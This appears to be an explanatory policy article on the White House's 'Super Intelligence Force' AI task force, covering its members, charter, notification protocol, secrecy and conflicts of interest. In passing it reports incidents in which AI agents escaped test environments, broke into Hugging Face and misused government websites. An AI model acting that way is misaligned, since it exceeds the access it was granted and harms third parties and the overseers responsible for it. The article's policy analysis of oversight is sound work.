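Five days after six AI company leaders signed the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to work out what the federal government should do about AI. It has a written charter and a 120-day deadline, so it comes closer to a formal review of AI controls than anything else the administration did in 2026. Some of its leaders have power over AI companies, but the charter requires them to work within existing authorities. None of their findings had become public by early December.

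### Who leads the task force

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on Saturday, 3 October, in an interview with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump confirmed it on social media the next day. In the post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he assigned the group to coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests.

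Clayton chairs the task force and is now the administration's AI czar, an informal title for the official who oversees AI policy across departments. David Sacks held the title until March. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal civil service's human resources agency. Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026) lists four members: Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles, who was still the White House chief of staff at the time. The outside advisers include Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.

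That makes ten people. Trump had said at the signing of the accord that he would name about ten to "watch over the whole enterprise", so this is probably the group he meant.

The published names do not include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department has both the export controls and the AI testing center, or Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP and the president's science and technology adviser. The lists may be incomplete, since Reuters wrote only that the members "will include" certain people. If Lutnick has no seat, the task force lacks the official who in June imposed the toughest federal restriction on an AI model that year.

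The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Wiles was also a member of the group. She has since left her post, and her successor presumably took over her role in the group, but the White House doesn't appear to have said so publicly.

Neither news agency mentions an executive order or a statute behind the task force. A charter can divide work among officials but can't give them new powers over companies. Ferguson could already demand OpenAI's documents before the task force existed, because Congress gave the FTC that power. Clayton, who chairs the group, has no comparable power.

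### Why Trump created it

The break-ins of the spring and summer probably influenced the task force's duties more than its creation. Reuters linked its creation to the alarm in September, when AI researchers warned that the technology could kill humans within a decade and lawmakers from both parties called for action. Trump's post emphasized American leadership. Clayton gave a similar reason, telling the Journal that Trump wanted the country to stay ahead and "the interests of the American people" to come first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

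The charter, however, mentions breaches and hacks, which suggests that its drafters had the incidents in mind. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported that Claude had misused government websites, the task force's leaders said the disclosure "underscores precisely why" Trump had established the group. Curi and colleagues published the leaders' statement in full. The statement is weaker evidence than the charter because the leaders wrote it after the announcement and used the incident to justify a new demand on the industry.

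### What the charter asks for

Most public information about the charter comes from the Journal's article. According to Reuters' summary, the task force will review AI-related risks and how the government currently learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton also told the Journal the group would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation.

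A review of reporting channels was overdue because no single office was responsible for receiving reports of AI incidents. On October 7, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip. It told the State Department about visa applications on October 8 and the task force about a wider set of cases on October 9. The company had to work out whom to tell. Naming one office to receive reports and pass them on would be an improvement, even if the task force did nothing else.

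The restriction to existing authorities has a bigger effect on the outcome. It allows some measures that critics had requested since July, such as a standard for securing test environments or an independent investigation of incidents, but probably not a general licensing system. Under the reported charter, the task force isn't asked to say which new laws it would want if existing ones prove inadequate.

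Nothing in the published accounts forbids Clayton from recommending legislation, but the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The aim of preventing overregulation partly settles the question the review is supposed to answer. It gives officials a reason to reject a proposal because it is regulation, before they work out how much of a burden it would be. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That is a fair argument against a long approval process, but hardly one against a deadline for reporting escaped agents.

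No published account of the charter mentions an investigation of the OpenAI or Anthropic break-ins, a role for independent auditors, a plan for the government to publish the final report, or who will carry out its recommendations after the 120 days. The task force also has no reported power to demand records, although Ferguson's agency has that power. The review may therefore recommend how to handle the next incident without establishing exactly what went wrong in the earlier ones.

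### How the task force divided the work

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday, 15 October, and adopted its charter. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started the 120-day period. The work has five parts, and most of the people leading them can't compel a company to do anything.

| Work | Who does it | Existing power over AI companies |
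|---|---|---|
| Study of AI risks | PCAST, the president's panel of science advisers | None |
| Carrying out the accord | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | None directly |
| Protocol for notifying the government of breaches | Michael | Influence over Pentagon contracts and supplier exclusions |
| Joint committee on AI | The Justice Department and the FTC | Lawsuits, demands for documents and, for the Justice Department, prosecutions |
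| Infrastructure and jobs | Kupor | None |

The task force, run by Clayton and Cairncross, is the first federal body known to have a task under the accord. It could make the accord more useful without turning it into law, for example by proposing a date by which each company should have an outside auditor or by suggesting what "robust" controls should include. The companies could refuse, but they would be refusing officials who have already shown they are willing to restrict AI models. Because the FTC's chairman is a vice chair, the task force could also get the companies guidance on which subjects to avoid at their meetings to comply with antitrust law.

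Kupor's assignment, data centers and jobs, has the least to do with the incidents. Both were political problems for Trump before the November elections, and a review of AI's effects on the country could reasonably include them. But Kupor's agency manages rules for federal employees and has no authority over power lines or private hiring. Asking him how the government could recruit AI experts might have been more useful, because Kratsios had told Congress in July that the testing center struggled to compete with private salaries.

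### The study by the president's science advisers

PCAST's report will evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can be used for good or harm; and "model control and accountability". If PCAST finds the biological risks serious, the administration would have a reason to widen the June order's testing scheme, which covers only hacking ability. Trump could do that with another order.

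Model control is the area closest to what happened with OpenAI and Anthropic. A useful study would have to address two failures. Developers had left openings in their test environments, and their models had carried on once outside. Anthropic has since used simulations to measure how often its models take harmful actions in such situations, and PCAST could ask other developers for the same figures. PCAST cannot require them, so it would depend on the companies' cooperation or on the government's own testers.

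Time is also short. The task force would need the study well before February to make proper use of it, but no due date is public. PCAST's members are mostly part-time advisers, and earlier councils often took many months over a report.

The public may learn more from PCAST's study than from the task force review that led to it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside advice to the government, normally requires panels like PCAST to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their documents available, with exceptions for classified matters. These requirements don't apply to a task force made up entirely of federal officials.

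### Emil Michael's notification protocol

Michael is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan. The system responds more directly to the 2026 incidents than anything else the task force is doing, because in nearly every case the government had depended on a company to disclose the incident. Its usefulness will depend on which events companies have to report and how quickly.

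The protocol needs a reporting threshold because people constantly get around the safeguards of popular chatbots, mostly with harmless results. If companies reported every jailbreak, officials would struggle to find the few that matter. A sensible rule might cover only jailbreaks that give people seriously dangerous help, such as a working attack on a power company. The threshold should probably be lower for agents, because an agent that gets out of its test environment has revealed a weakness even if it harms nobody. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June were of this kind.

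The task force's statement of 9 October used the word "immediately" but gave no deadline in hours. It said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, more than a week before the company contacted the government. Under the 72-hour limit Congress set for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, officials would have heard about them by 3 October at the latest. A short first notice would have been enough, with details to follow.

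The legal basis is still unclear. In the statement, the leaders told companies to "honor their obligations" and mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. They may have meant the accord, which contains no promise to notify the government, or some other document that doesn't appear to be public. They also told Anthropic to offer help to the affected organizations and to any Americans who had been harmed, again without naming a law that required it.

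A general reporting system could also fall under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an issue that press coverage of the task force has largely overlooked. Under the Act, an agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies normally needs approval from the White House budget office, and it must first ask the public for comments. This applies to voluntary requests as well as compulsory ones. The usual comment periods add up to 90 days, though officials can ask for emergency approval. The Act exempts some intelligence activities, but routine accident reports from American companies probably wouldn't qualify. If Michael's protocol applies to the whole industry, he may have to publish at least an outline of it.

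Companies also have to trust the people who receive their reports, and Anthropic has little reason to trust Michael. He wrote the memorandum that justified excluding the company from Pentagon work in March, and an honest report of a security failure could give him new evidence that the company is a supply-chain risk. Ferguson's FTC is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company might reasonably have its lawyers examine every sentence before sending a report, and the delay would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

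Aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration started a program in 1975 for pilots to report near misses, but many pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and pilots who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

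A similar arrangement for AI could send reports of near misses to the Commerce Department's testing center, which has technical staff and no enforcement powers. Reports of break-ins with real victims would go straight to law enforcement. The center would need more money and clearer independence from the White House, where some of its senior officials are reportedly moving. But it would still be a better place for candid reports than the office of an official who has fought publicly with one of the main developers.

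### An intelligence chief instead of a science adviser

In 2025 OSTP led the work on the AI Action Plan, and in July 2026 the White House said Kratsios was monitoring OpenAI's breach. By October the lead had passed to Clayton. The shift began earlier, when the June order put the NSA, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as dangerous. It is also incomplete, because Kratsios will help direct the risk study as co-chair of PCAST with Sacks, and officials from the testing center are due to report to him and Cairncross.

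The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced Clayton's swearing-in on 3 August, two months before he also took on responsibility for AI. His ODNI biography lists degrees in economics from Cambridge and law from the University of Pennsylvania. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, from 2017 to 2020, and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

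Clayton has no training in computer science, but his background is relevant because he knows how disclosure rules work and how embarrassing a late disclosure can be. In 2017 he had to announce that hackers had broken into the commission's own filing system the year before. In 2018 the commission under him told listed companies to inform investors promptly about serious cyberattacks.

Kratsios, who isn't a scientist either, studied politics at Princeton and worked in technology investment and at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. The differences between the two men's offices matter more than the differences between their backgrounds.

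An intelligence director can see what foreign governments are doing with AI, including secret attempts to steal American models, and can discuss classified tests with the NSA. He also attends meetings with the president fairly routinely. Kratsios' briefing on the breach, by contrast, led to no public action. If the biggest danger is that China steals a model or uses one to attack American networks, Clayton is a natural choice.

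In the incidents that led to the reporting demand, no foreign power ordered OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face or told Claude to fill in visa applications. Preventing a repeat depends on how developers build test environments and train their models, and OSTP or NIST has more experience with these technical questions than intelligence officers do. An office that mainly handles foreign threats may also give too little attention to accidents at home.

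Secrecy is another disadvantage of having the intelligence director run the review. Congress allows him to withhold records that would reveal how his agencies get information, and much of his office's work is classified. The administration had already refused to release any of its testing framework. Records of the review could be even harder to obtain, although companies need to know what went wrong to avoid another incident.

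Full incident reports also raise a privacy concern, because they may include logs of an agent's actions, which could contain victims' passwords, private files or messages. Americans might accept a cybersecurity agency such as CISA holding this material, but many would be less comfortable if it went to an intelligence director or a Pentagon office, particularly since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about mass surveillance. The protocol could reduce this concern by limiting what companies send and what officials may do with it.

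### Possible conflicts of interest

Sacks advises the task force from outside and co-chairs the panel writing its risk study, so he can influence the evidence and then advise officials on what to conclude from it. He is also a venture capitalist, and in 2025 the White House gave him an ethics waiver so that he could work on AI policy despite his investments. He also reportedly helped persuade Trump to call off the first signing of the June order.

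Other PCAST members have a direct interest in the findings. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to the panel in March. Both signed the accord, which Zuckerberg drafted. A study of "model control and accountability" would have to consider whether promises like theirs are enough. They know the technology well, and a panel with no industry members would miss a lot, but they could contribute as witnesses and leave the conclusions about accountability to members who don't sell AI models or chips.

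Rice served for years on the board of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and the military. Kupor was a senior executive at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Neither fact shows that their advice is biased, and nobody has documented a task force decision that benefited a member or adviser. Federal officials such as Kupor generally need a waiver to work on matters that affect their own investments, but that rule doesn't apply to outside advisers who hold no government position.

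Accounts differ on whether Sacks is a member of the task force. Reuters calls him an external adviser, while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the task force "also includes" him. His status matters legally because the 1972 law on advisory committees exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice only give advice, the task force can probably keep its meetings closed.

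The White House could address most of these concerns by publishing the advisers' financial interests and the matters they had stayed out of. There is no sign that it has done so. Trump did say the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. That could balance the advice it gets if those groups see the proposals before officials settle them.

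### Proposals from outside the government

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, supported the idea of the task force three days after Trump announced it. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that the industry can regulate itself effectively, but that safety, security and public trust require it to work with others, including the government. He also thinks the United States should lead in identifying new threats and safety risks from AI.

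Nguyen's position lies between the accord, which gave the government no role, and critics' demands for binding law. It fits the task force's charter well, since officials can cooperate with companies without new powers. The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI's voluntary relationship with the government's testers led to no known warning before the Hugging Face breach, even though the company's staff had seen agents escaping their limits for weeks. To have made a difference, the collaboration would have needed to include access to internal alerts about those escapes.

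*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026), published eleven days before Trump's announcement, proposed an AI "compact" built around capability, control and continuity, with clear accountability and safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. The task force took up part of this agenda when it asked PCAST to study infrastructure and accountability. But a study does not itself put safeguards in place, and electricity companies still have no public guidance on whom to call about a rogue agent.

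### Progress by December and the February deadline

The most visible step after the first meeting came from the Justice Department. By 6 November it had created the Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its main link to the White House group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This task force is separate from the White House's Super Intelligence Force and from the team that Trump told the department to set up in late 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

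*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the new unit's stated purpose is to ensure that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". That description fits criminals who misuse AI better than it fits a developer whose agent breaks into another company unprompted. The unit could help the FTC with civil cases against developers, but federal hacking law would still require human intent.

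Little else is public. In early November the White House mentioned the PCAST study when the Associated Press asked about the testing center, so officials still considered the study part of their plans. Neither the study nor Michael's protocol appears to have been published by early December, seven weeks into the review. For almost two months, companies had faced a demand to report incidents without published instructions on how to do it.

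The report is due on 12 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the meeting on 15 October, or on 1 February if they run from Trump's announcement. There is no known penalty for missing the deadline. Even if the task force meets it, the report might not be made public, since officials finished the testing framework on time in July and then kept it secret. By mid-February, the Congress elected in November will have been in session for nearly six weeks. Its committees can call Clayton to testify about the report and can subpoena the companies' records, which his task force cannot do.
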